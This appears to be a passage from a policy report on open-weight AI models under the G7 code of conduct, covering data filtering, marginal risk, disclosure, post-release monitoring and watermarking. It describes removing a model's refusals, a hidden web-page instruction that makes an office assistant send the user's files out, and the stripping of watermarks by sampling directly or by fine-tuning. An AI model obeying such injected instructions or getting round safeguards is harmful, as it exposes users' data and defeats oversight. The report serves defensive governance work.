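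Two later studies improve on the method, both using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that mostly harmless articles could stay in the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The effect of removing tokens grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that matter are hundreds of times larger.

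In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reused some of the removed documents by adjusting the model at intervals during training to make it worse at predicting them. For a model with about one billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to reach the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much text, but still only as much as a shelf of books contains.

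Results from a larger commercial model are less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained GPT-OSS, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. The remaining half may have been enough for the model to learn from. Casper and colleagues add that developers often don't say how much they filtered, so it is hard to tell why some attempts succeed and others fail. They also doubt that filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity, because both rely on the same knowledge. For now, filtering mainly makes misuse that depends on specialized facts slower and more expensive.

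Under Action 8, organizations commit to "conducting, collaborating on and investing in" safety research and to investing in tools that reduce risk. A company with a hosted model can meet much of this commitment by improving its filters and monitoring. An open-weight developer should focus on safeguards that still work after download, and on ways of testing them. This doesn't require a large research budget. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models, so a small laboratory could try the method on its own data and report whether it worked, which the G7 also encourages.

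### The same model, hosted and downloaded

A company whose new model is good at chemistry might decide that no more than 10 out of 1,000 varied requests for help with chemical weapons may produce a useful answer.

The company first tests the model as a hosted service. The model refuses 900 of the 1,000 requests. A separate filter blocks 95 of the remaining 100 answers, and chemists judge three of the five that get through to be useful. The service passes easily. In practice, the company would also suspend anyone who kept making such requests.

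The company then tests the model as a downloader could use it. It trains away the refusals and leaves out the filter, and there are no accounts to suspend. The model has the same knowledge of chemistry as before, but it now answers all 1,000 requests. The chemists find 600 of the answers useful, which is 60 times the limit.

Training the model to refuse more firmly would improve the first result but barely change the second. So the company trains a new model without the hazardous documents. With its refusals removed, the new model gives eight useful answers, which is under the limit. Then the testers connect it to a search engine, as any user could, and the number rises to 40. The company can keep the model on its servers, where the original already passed. If it still wants to publish, it has to work out how many of those 40 answers a person could have found with the search engine alone.

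### Marginal risk and its limits

That question is about marginal risk. If the model gives 40 useful answers and a person could have found 35 of them without it, its marginal contribution is five. The company could make the same comparison with other models. If people can already download a rival's model that gives 38 useful answers under the same conditions, publishing this one changes very little.

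The case for judging releases this way is that it measures the effect of the decision to publish. Withholding a model does not protect anyone from an equally capable one already on thousands of computers, and it deprives researchers and businesses of its benefits. Developers have largely accepted this reasoning. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do so little once the weights were published. Reflection AI rated all four of Beam's major risks as "Limited", a rating it defines partly by comparison with similar open-weight models.

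Marginal assessments have a weakness, because each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose the most dangerous downloadable model gives 100 useful answers out of 1,000, and every developer considers an increase of 20 acceptable. After ten such releases the figure is 300, and each developer can truthfully say that it added little. The OECD calls this the "boiling frog" effect and advises against relying on marginal assessments alone. Wallace and colleagues similarly warn that, under their own method, a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any single large step.

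The biology tests show signs of this. In August 2025, OpenAI compared GPT-OSS with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. By November 2026, GPT-OSS was itself part of the baseline for Beam, along with much newer models. On dangerous pathogens, Beam led the next model by only 0.3 percentage points, which is close to nothing in marginal terms. But all 13 models in that comparison beat the human experts' reference score, which someone worried about the absolute level would find more striking.

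A fixed ceiling would stop the drift, and Action 1 gives some support for one, because its standard of "unreasonable risks" does not depend on what competitors have published. Thinking Machines also says that staying within the existing frontier is "important but not sufficient", and it considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. But once one careless developer has published a model above the ceiling, developers who respect it hold back models that would have added almost no danger. The safer course is to apply both standards and to set the ceiling before seeing the test results.

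## What must an open-weight developer disclose, and to whom?

An open-weight developer should publish a report on each significant model it releases, so that users know what the model can and cannot do (Action 3). It should also share information about dangers with other developers, governments, civil society and academia (Action 4), which can include details too sensitive to publish. The two duties are hardest to reconcile when a developer discovers a dangerous capability in a model that people have already downloaded.

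### What belongs in the public report

Action 3 asks developers to publish transparency reports for "all new significant releases". The reports should cover the developer's safety, security and human rights evaluations, the model's abilities and limits, and its possible harms, such as bias or loss of privacy. They should also include the results of red-teaming used to assess whether the model was ready to leave development. The reports should be clear enough for deployers and users to understand them and use the model properly.

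The G7 did not prescribe a format. Many developers already publish a model card, which describes a model's uses, limits and test results, and some add a longer technical report on how they built and tested it. A model card would comply if it included the information listed in Action 3, but benchmark scores and installation instructions alone would not be enough.

This report is still needed when the weights are public. Anyone who has the weights can measure the model's size, study its internal workings and run new tests. But the weights contain no list of the training documents, and researchers can usually recover only fragments that the model has memorized. The weights also don't show which tests the developer ran, which ones the model failed or what the developer built it for. A hospital could test a downloaded model on its own records and still not know whether the developer had checked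 the model's advice on doses for children.

A developer's report on an open-weight model should also describe what happens when people alter the model. Wallace and colleagues published their worst-case tests of retrained versions of GPT-OSS in August 2025, the month OpenAI released the model, so downstream developers could read about those versions early. The developer's report should say which safeguards are in the weights and which exist only on the developer's servers. Otherwise a company might build a product on the downloaded weights and assume that they include a filter that runs only on those servers.

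In their May 2026 document on openness, the G7 digital ministers said that anyone who describes an AI as "open" should at least state which components are available. They also stressed transparency about licence terms and limits on use.

Developers should keep these reports up to date even though the published weights never change, because people keep learning about the model after release. A company that hosts its model can email customers when it finds a problem, but an open-weight developer doesn't know who has copies. A public notice is the only way to reach everyone who has one, and it works only if they look for it. People who republish the model may also omit the original model card.

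Downstream developers who publish altered weights should report their own changes and link to the original model card. The G7 did not define a "significant" release, but a version with its refusals removed should count, even if the fine-tuning took only an afternoon. A compressed copy that behaves like the original probably should not count as significant.

### Policies and training data

Under Action 5, developers should disclose their governance and risk management policies. For an open-weight developer, the most useful one to publish is the policy on releasing weights, including who makes the decision, which tests come first and what result would stop publication. Readers can then compare a release with the developer's own rules.

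Action 5 also covers privacy policies, including policies on users' prompts and the model's outputs. A promise to delete prompts after 30 days can apply to a model the developer hosts but not to a downloaded copy, because prompts entered there never reach the developer. The developer should say so plainly, since whoever runs the copy is responsible for the data.

Action 11, on training data, is worded more weakly. The G7 only encourages developers to manage data quality and to protect privacy and intellectual property, and it mentions transparency as one possible measure. It does say that developers should comply with applicable law. The timing of these measures matters more when the weights are open. If the training data include someone's medical record, the developer has to find it before releasing the weights, because every downloaded copy of the model might repeat it.

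In the G7's openness document, full disclosure of training data means explaining where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them. It also means listing every public dataset and every dataset available from third parties, with directions for obtaining them. G7 ministers require this for the label "Open Source AI" when a developer cannot share the data. They set no such condition for "Open Weights", so a developer can use that label correctly without disclosing anything about its data.

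Some details are better kept private. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, advises developers in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) not to reveal the specific data that improved a model's performance on biology tests, though it says they may wish to announce that they left out a subject such as virology. A complete list of the removed documents would show anyone who wanted to teach the model that subject again which documents to use. But a developer can safely publish the share of documents it removed and how well the filter worked, which would help other developers learn which filters are worth using.

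### Are open-weight developers more transparent in practice?

Open-weight developers are more transparent on average, but mainly because of two companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. It judged each company on its flagship model, usually the one it offered in May 2025. Two researchers scored each answer independently, and the companies could then dispute the results.

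The standard requires more than a general assurance. For example, a developer gets the point for data size only if it gives a figure, such as three trillion tokens. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI earned one of the 20 points on training data for its hosted model o3, because it named its web crawler and explained how websites could block it. Its statement that it used "diverse datasets" earned no points.

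The five open-weight developers averaged 50 points and the eight others averaged 35. The table gives each group's average percentage of points, calculated from the individual companies' scores.

| Subject | Open-weight developers | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 50 | 35 |
| Basic information about the model | 80 | 13 |
| Size, content and availability of training data | 32 | 5 |
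| Risks and risk testing | 40 | 28 |
| Safeguards and their effectiveness | 32 | 40 |
| Monitoring after release | 40 | 45 |

The open-weight developers have their largest lead on basic information, such as a model's size and architecture, much of which anyone could learn from the download anyway. They do worse than the other developers on safeguards and on monitoring after release.

Scores also varied widely among open-weight developers. IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, scored 66. The three most influential open-weight developers scored much lower. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and Meta scored 31. Open-weight developers had a higher average score than the others but a lower median, at 32 compared with 37.

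Having business customers may explain high scores better than openness does. Companies that build on a model want to know what they are building on, and IBM and AI21 Labs both sell mainly to other companies. Writer does too, and it scored 72 without publishing its flagship model's weights. The index covers only 13 companies, too few to separate the effect of business customers from that of openness. Companies that prepared their own reports for the researchers also scored higher, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not prepare reports.

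The results on risk are the most relevant to Action 3. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Two of the four, IBM and AI21 Labs, were open-weight developers. Wan and colleagues add that model cards and technical reports often leave out essential facts about the model, so publishing a model card is poor evidence that a developer has followed the code.

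Disclosure also seems to be getting worse. Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the company released no technical report for Llama 4. Part of the drop may be because the researchers made many of the index's questions harder in 2025. But a separate study of downloads, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), found a similar trend. Models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of open-model downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

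A legal duty to disclose does not guarantee useful detail. Google released Gemma 4, an open-weight model, in April 2026 and last updated the model's training-data summary on 31 July, two days before the EU could begin enforcing the requirement to publish one. *Gemma 4* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gave the summary a C for both transparency (59.54%) and usefulness (53.6%).

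Google scored 90% for transparency on how it processed the data, but on public datasets it scored only 7% for transparency and zero for usefulness. The EU's template calls for a list of large datasets, but Google instead wrote that they came from sectors such as education, government and law. A publisher could not tell from that whether Google had used a particular collection of books. The summary was also nearly the same as the one for Gemini 3 Pro, a hosted model, so Google disclosed little extra about the data behind the model whose weights it released.

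### What if the developer discovers a danger after release?

Suppose a developer publishes a model in January and 50,000 people download it. In September, a university team reports that a day of fine-tuning makes the model good at breaking into a common type of hospital equipment. Nobody knows of any attack.

This is the kind of "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities" that the G7 wants developers to share under Action 4, though it may not yet be an incident. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, from information sharing, a continuing exchange that can include early warnings. Action 4 covers both, so it applies even if no one has been harmed.

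The developer could publish everything, including the team's training data and settings. Equipment makers could then reproduce the attack and fix their products, and downstream developers would know what they were using. But anyone with a copy of the model would also have instructions for the attack. An open-weight developer can't block the dangerous use before publishing, as the operator of a hosted model could.

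The developer could instead tell only a government agency. The agency might warn hospitals and equipment makers privately, but it could not contact everyone who had built on the model, because nobody has a list of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that these downstream developers inherit the model's flaws. One of them might be selling an assistant that can run code on hospital computers and not know why that had become more dangerous.

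An industry body would leave out many of the same people. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which is close to the list in Action 4. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, they have since exchanged information on security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards. But in May 2026 the arrangement covered only six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the five open-weight developers in the transparency index, only Meta belonged. The Forum plans to include other frontier companies, but a small firm that fine-tunes models for hospitals is unlikely to be among them.

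Not disclosing a capability to anyone makes sense only if nobody else will find it, which is unlikely when one university team found it with a day of fine-tuning.

### What can "responsibly" mean?

The G7 did not define responsible sharing, but the Forum's guidance on biology tests sorts information into three groups. Under this guidance, developers should generally publish their main findings, general methods and the limits of their studies. They should share detailed methods and full descriptions of a threat only with trusted experts, other developers and governments. They should disclose specific vulnerabilities only to those who need the information to protect the model or the public.

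Under this guidance, developers should not publish exploitable flaws "until fixed". Open-weight models may never meet that condition because old copies stay in use, so the rule, read literally, could keep their flaws secret for good. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests sharing the information more widely after a set period, such as 12 months, which suits open release better.

In the hospital case, a year would be too long. A sensible plan would be for the developer to give the full details at once to the equipment makers, the government's cybersecurity agency and the cloud companies that host the model. The makers can write a fix, and the cloud companies can watch for attempts to fine-tune the model for this purpose. After perhaps 30 days, the developer would publish a warning and update the model card on the same day. In the warning, the developer would name the model and the type of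 equipment, tell hospitals which update to install and advise downstream developers to restrict the model's access to hospital networks, but leave out the training data and settings.

The code supports this division. Under Action 3, developers should keep their public reports current, so a model card that still described the model as harmless would be hard to defend. Action 4 allows developers to give some recipients more detail than others, but it also mentions reporting relevant information to the public, so a private briefing alone would not fully meet it.

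The main objection is that even a vague warning helps attackers find the method. If a day of fine-tuning is enough, they may need to know little more than that it works. This is a good reason to delay the warning until hospitals have had time to install the fix, but a weaker reason to withhold the warning altogether, since attackers may discover the method themselves while hospitals remain unprepared.

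In biology, a public warning would help defenders less, because hospitals can update their equipment in weeks but nobody can update human immunity to a new pathogen that quickly. The warning would still help attackers choose a model. The Forum's guidance is not entirely consistent here. The Forum advises evaluators to name a model that is already public, so that outside experts can work on the problem, but also advises them not to publish which model has a flaw that could significantly increase biological risks. The second rule seems safer for the most serious cases. The developer could still announce that it had raised its overall risk rating, without describing the capability, and give the details to the authorities.

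A developer also has selfish reasons to call a finding too dangerous to publish, since publishing it might embarrass the company or drive away customers. Under Action 4, reporting should also protect intellectual property, which a reluctant company could use as another excuse. An outside body, such as a government testing institute, should therefore have a say in what stays private and for how long.

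Such institutes can also publish findings themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after its release in November 2025 and published the results. CAISI began testing its successor, Kimi K3, before the weights were released. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the weights as still to come.

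Published test results can warn the public about a model's abilities without explaining how to carry out an attack. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But in 41 tasks based on flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run its own code. The strongest models in the comparison succeeded in 20 of the 41 on average. Defenders could learn from these results that they should prepare for attackers using Kimi K3, and that it was still well behind the best models at one difficult kind of attack.

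*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the British institute's warning that defenders have "a short window" before today's leading cyber capabilities may become available without the same safeguards.

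## What can be monitored or fixed once weights are public?

After publishing weights, a developer can still look for flaws in its own copy of the model, take reports from outsiders and publish corrected versions. It cannot watch how people use downloaded copies or make anyone install a correction. The developer can therefore carry out only part of Action 2, which covers monitoring and fixing problems after deployment. Action 7, which covers marking AI-generated content, is also harder to follow, because people who download a model choose the software that runs it.

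### Which parts of Action 2 depend on seeing the model in use?

In the heading of Action 2, the G7 put "where appropriate" before incidents and patterns of misuse, but not before vulnerabilities. This distinction suits open release quite well, because a vulnerability is a property of the model, which the developer still has, while incidents and misuse happen on other people's computers. In the detailed text, the G7 dropped the distinction and said developers should monitor for all three, as appropriate to the level of risk.

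| What developers should do | Does it require access to usage? | What an open-weight developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor for vulnerabilities | No | Keep testing its own copy with new methods of attack |
| Monitor for incidents | Mostly | Learn of them from users, hosting firms or the press |
| Monitor for emerging risks | Partly | Repeat its tests with newer tools and follow outside research |
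| Monitor for misuse | Yes | See misuse on its own servers, or hear of it from others |
| Act on problems | No, but it requires control over the copies | Publish a correction and a warning |
| Encourage outside reports, for example with bounties | No | Everything a hosted developer can do |
| Keep records of reported incidents | No | Record whatever reaches it |

The G7 says developers "should" monitor, but only encourages them to consider bounties and to keep records. Apart from the search for vulnerabilities, those last two measures, which have the weakest wording, are the only ones an open-weight developer can carry out in full.

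Outsiders can track some emerging risks without usage data. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested open-weight models on hacking tasks and simulated networks. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the institute found that these models trailed hosted ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months previously. A developer can run such tests on its own model for years after release, but they only measure what people could do with the model and can't show how people actually use it.

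### One flaw, two developers

Suppose an AI model works as an office assistant, and a hidden sentence on a web page can make it send the user's files to a stranger. One company hosts such a model for 10,000 customers. A second company has published the weights of a similar model and 10,000 copies are in use, but it doesn't know how many.

The first company detects the problem within two days because its monitoring software finds 40 conversations with the same odd instruction followed by an upload. The second company learns of it only in the sixth week, when a user posts a complaint on the model's download page.

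Diagnosing an attack is easier for a company that hosts its own model, because its records include the exact instruction, model version and settings. A company that releases weights may receive a complaint about a fine-tuned copy running on someone else's software. Its engineers can try the same instruction on the original weights. If the attack works, they have found the flaw, but if it fails, they need the user's altered copy, which the user's employer may not want to share.

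The first company blocks the instruction with a filter that afternoon and retrains the model over the next two weeks. The second company can retrain just as fast and publishes a corrected version in week eight. But such an update works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it, as noted in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI. If 60% of holders install the new version, 4,000 copies remain unfixed.

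Some of those 4,000 holders will have fine-tuned the model, so they have to repeat their own training on the corrected weights instead of just replacing a file. Their versions probably share the flaw. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that hostile prompts designed for a base model work better on its fine-tuned versions than prompts designed for unrelated models do.

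The first company can tell all its customers about the flaw and tell the 40 affected users which files they lost. The second can post a general warning, but it cannot know whose files were lost.

The first company could also withdraw the model within minutes. The second can only take down the old download, which stops new copies but doesn't affect the 4,000 already downloaded. That is worth doing if 500 people a week are still downloading the flawed version. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends halting downloads to slow the spread of a harmful model and releasing a safer replacement to help make it obsolete.

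The figure of 60% would be too optimistic for some other flaws. This flaw harms the people who hold the weights, so they have a good reason to update. If the model instead wrote effective malware, criminals would keep the old version. Corrected versions therefore protect users from accidents much better than they protect everyone else from malicious users.

### Reports from users, researchers and the press

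The easiest substitute for monitoring is the issue page of a model's repository on a download site such as Hugging Face, where users can publicly report faults. Developers will hear about faults that bother honest, fairly technical people, but not from anyone misusing the model or from customers who don't know which model is inside a product. A public page is also a bad place to describe a security flaw, so the developer should offer a private address for those reports.

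People often don't know where to report a problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on expert views from three US government workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Some workshop participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour rather than an ordinary security flaw. Another said that people tend to ignore automatic requests for feedback unless they are unhappy. An open-weight developer can solve the first problem by adding two lines of reporting instructions to the download page.

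Bounties, which are payments for finding flaws, suit open-weight models well because testers can study the model's internal workings and make as many attempts as they like. But bounties don't reveal what has already gone wrong. Paying for every prompt that gets round a model's refusals also makes little sense when anyone can train the refusals away. The money is better spent on flaws that hurt honest users, like the one in the office assistant, and on dangerous abilities that the developer's own tests missed.

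Incident databases collect cases of harm from many AI systems. Rao and colleagues mention three, including one that the OECD runs. Each database has its own criteria for what counts as an incident, and workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Harm that affects thousands of people slightly may never appear. Developers who host their models face the same gaps, but they can also check their own records. With an open-weight model, a journalist may be able to show that a video is fake without finding out which model made it. This evidence is mostly expert opinion, so it doesn't tell us how many incidents the databases miss.

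### Tracing copies and derivatives

A developer that can find the models derived from its own can warn their maintainers. Repositories make it possible to find some of these models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, traced 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1.

Such family trees depend on people saying which model they started from, and many don't. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that developers and users are interested in tracing models, but that tracing is rare because documentation is incomplete. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) gives an idea of how much is missing. A simple program that searched the text of model cards found the right base model in 54% of about 2,000 test cases. The test data left out the separate field where uploaders can name the base model, so a developer with access to the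 full pages would probably do better.

Researchers can also compare the models themselves to trace their lineage. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* proposes looking at which texts each model has become better at predicting, because a fine-tuned model should keep some of its parent's gains. Casper and colleagues warn that tracing every model on Hugging Face with existing methods would require comparing millions of pairs of models. Models merged from several parents are especially hard to place.

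None of these methods will find copies that their owners never uploaded, which probably include most copies inside companies and nearly all of those that criminals use. Developers also seem to rarely use the methods. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models and found no mention of provenance measures, which help people identify a model and trace where it came from. Some developers may have used such measures without reporting it.

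### Hosting firms, repositories and licences

A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can do much of what the original developer can't, including looking for abuse, closing accounts and installing a corrected version for all of them. If one cloud company runs 3,000 of the 4,000 unfixed copies in the example, contacting that company might be enough to reduce the number to 1,000.

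The developer learns only what the hosting firm tells it. Rao and colleagues note that usage records may contain personal data that a firm can't lawfully share without consent, and that promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Reporting only totals would avoid most of these problems. For example, a firm could report that it closed 12 accounts for writing malware last month without revealing anyone's prompts. Developers could ask for such reports when they make hosting agreements, though a permissive licence lets other firms host the model without one.

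A repository operator sees uploads and downloads but not what people do with the files afterwards. It can still attach warnings, remove models and require people to identify themselves before downloading. Tse and colleagues regard repositories and downstream deployers as the main remaining places for checks on users. But Casper and colleagues report that platforms like Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Removal also has a drawback, because people can still share a model privately, with no public page on which to post a warning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open-weight models, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern.

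If the developer also runs a hosted version, abuse there can hint at what people are doing with downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues recommend using this kind of indirect evidence. This evidence is biased, because careful attackers prefer downloaded copies.

Licence terms don't help a developer detect anything, and Tse and colleagues point out that restrictions on use often disappear when people upload derived models. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said that many organizations don't check whether people use altered models for prohibited purposes, even for child sexual abuse material. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that documents, norms and licences need technical detection and enforcement to back them up.

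For Action 2, a licence that requires businesses to report serious incidents and install security fixes within 30 days would be more useful than a long list of banned uses. But the developer might lose the G7's "Open Weights" label because of these conditions, since the label requires an open source licence.

### Why a service's watermark disappears after download

Under Action 7, developers should provide reliable ways to identify AI-generated content "where technically feasible", for example by watermarking. The provenance information should identify the service or model but need not include anything about the user. Developers should also try to offer a tool for checking whether content came from their system.

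A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and separate software then picks one. To add a watermark, a company changes how that software picks. At each step, the software uses a secret key to select, say, a quarter of the vocabulary and makes those tokens slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can then count the favoured tokens in a text. Ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 50, and 90 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

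The software that watermarks text by favouring certain tokens is not part of the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) explains that people who run the weights themselves can pick tokens directly from the model's own probabilities, which produces text with no watermark. This takes no skill, and a user with ordinary software may never know that the hosted version had a watermark. Labels that an app adds to image files are also missing when people run the model without that app.

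A developer can publish its watermarking software with the weights and switch it on by default. Anyone can switch it off, but many people with no reason to hide their use of AI will leave it on. The UK AI Security Institute considers removable watermarks useful for studying how AI-generated content spreads.

### Marks built into the weights

The alternative is to train the model itself to favour the chosen tokens. The developer trains a second copy of the model to imitate the output of a watermarked version. The preference is then in the weights, so ordinary software produces marked text. However, fine-tuning can weaken the mark even when nobody intends it to.

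In 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether existing watermarks survive compression, fine-tuning and merging, which combines the weights of several models. Most survived some of these changes, but none survived all of them.

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, measured how fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters affects detection of its watermark. Before fine-tuning, their detector recognized about 98% of watermarked texts and wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones. After they fine-tuned the model on a subject such as mathematics, the detector recognized 15–25% of its texts on that subject and 28–40% of its other texts. They also trained a watermark to withstand merging with other models. With one common merging technique, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points compared with the standard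 method.

Newer watermarks last longer, but fine-tuning still weakens them. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that its detector recognized 70% of watermarked texts after 300 rounds of fine-tuning, compared with at most 48% for earlier methods. After 1,500 rounds it recognized 37%. At the setting used for these figures, the detector wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts, so a university that checked 1,000 essays written by human students would wrongly accuse about 50 of them.

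Two other projects address different weaknesses. *MarkTune* (2025) describes a built-in watermark that balances text quality and ease of detection nearly as well as a service's watermark. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports better resistance to rewording and fine-tuning, but leaves detection with statistical guarantees to future work.

Developers can mark the output of an open-weight text model, but the marking is not yet reliable once people have altered the model. A developer that wants to follow Action 7 can publish watermarking software, consider building a mark into the model, and report how well that mark survives fine-tuning. It should not suggest that unmarked text was written by a person.

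Companies that build products on the model are better placed to mark content because they control the software that runs it, and the European Union puts the main duty on them. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) says that the AI Act's transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026 and that a voluntary code helps companies meet them. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* says that the code encourages, but does not require, firms that supply a model on its own to build in marks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) adds that a company selling a product based on that model may rely on such a mark but remains responsible for complying. The same division of work would make sense under Action 7.

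### Does "where appropriate" excuse what a developer can't do?

An open-weight developer could argue that the G7's qualifications excuse it from anything open release makes impossible, such as reviewing usage records that don't exist. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) supports a similar view of regulation, and gives watermarking for language models as an example of a requirement that governments cannot enforce for open models. This reading also fits the rest of the code. Action 6 leaves developers free to publish, but every open release would violate Action 2 if a lack of usage data were enough to violate it.

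A critic could reply that the developer made monitoring impossible by releasing the weights when it could have kept the model on its servers. On this view, the developer should count the loss of monitoring as a reason against release. The G7 wants monitoring to match the level of risk, which would mean little if the developer of a very dangerous model could avoid monitoring it by giving up the ability to do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) includes the difficulty of monitoring among the risks that call for thorough testing before release.

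A developer should account for the loss of monitoring when it decides whether to publish weights, but it cannot be expected to monitor their use afterwards. Suppose a company expects 100 serious attempts at misuse a year and thinks that monitoring on its own servers would stop 90. It should judge a hosted release by the remaining ten and an open release by all 100. If it decides that 100 is acceptable and publishes the weights, nobody can reasonably blame it later for not reading its users' prompts.

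The estimate of 90 has to be realistic, because hosted services miss things too. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that hosted developers have a limited view of what people do with their models, and that customers can sometimes override safeguards through hosted fine-tuning. They still conclude that an open-weight model should cross a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They give Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as an example of caution. Z.AI first had selected security partners test the model, then widened hosted access, and planned to publish the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

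The loss of monitoring hardly matters for a model that sorts invoices, and an issue page and a contact address may be enough. The loss of watermarks matters most for models that make realistic images, voices or video. Before publishing such a model, a developer should assume that the people most determined to deceive others will produce unmarked fakes.

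## What does the OECD reporting form ask, and does it ask about open release?

The OECD asks organizations how they test, secure, document and monitor their AI systems, but neither version of its form has a question about publishing weights. An open-weight developer can raise the subject in several of its answers.

### The two versions of the form

The OECD launched the first version of the reporting form on 7 February 2025, after a trial the previous summer. Ema and colleagues list 17 organizations that helped to shape it, including the open-weight developers Meta and Mistral AI, a French company. The form had 39 questions in seven sections, and organizations answered nearly all of them in their own words, with no limit on length.

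Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. It has the same seven sections but 31 numbered questions, most of them with follow-ups. It combines tick boxes with written answers. The OECD wanted to simplify reporting, especially for small and medium-sized companies, and tested the new version with organizations from seven countries (OECD, 2026).

| Section | Questions in 2025 | Questions in 2026 | References to weights or open source |
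|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | 6 | None |
| Managing risks and information security | 8 | 8 | Keeping weights secure (both versions) |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | 6 | None |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | 5 | None |
| Content authentication | 2 | 2 | Open-source projects, as an example (2026) |
| Safety research | 4 | 2 | Open-source safety tools, as an example (2026) |
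| Human and global interests | 4 | 2 | None |

In version 2.0 of the form, the OECD separates model developers, application developers and deployers, and recommends each question to one or more of these roles. For example, it recommends question 18, on the sources of training data, mainly to model developers. But the roles don't separate developers who publish weights from those who only host their models, and a company that does both fills in one form covering both. In question 7A, the OECD asks respondents to distinguish between types of AI system where relevant, and gives generative and agentic AI as examples, but it doesn't suggest distinguishing between hosted and downloadable models.

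The OECD did update the form for other changes in the technology. Question 14 is entirely about AI agents, which can plan and act with some independence, and parts of eight other questions also cover them. The OECD has covered open weights in separate advice to governments. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* introduces the trade-offs of openness, but developers don't report against it.

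### Where open source and weights come up

Version 2.0 refers to open source twice, but neither reference is about releasing models. In question 27.D, the OECD lists "open-source initiatives" among the ways an organization might improve content authentication. In 28.A, it gives contributions to open-source safety tools as an example of safety research. Neither version of the form has a question about licences.

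The form mentions weights only in connection with security. Question 11.C has a tick box for storing weights, datasets and algorithms in "secure, access-controlled environments". An open-weight developer can truthfully tick it for its unreleased models, but not for models the public can download.

Earlier versions of the form implied that developers might release weights on purpose. The trial form, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), asked about reducing the risk of "unsanctioned release", a phrase from Action 6 which suggests that developers may also sanction a release. The OECD dropped that phrase from the 2025 form but still asked about "proprietary and unreleased model weights". In version 2.0 it dropped "unreleased" as well. These changes were probably a side effect of shortening the questions and not a change of policy, but the current form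 contains no hint that some developers publish weights on purpose.

### Questions that assume a hosted service

Several questions in version 2.0 fit a company that runs its own model much better than one that has given the model away:

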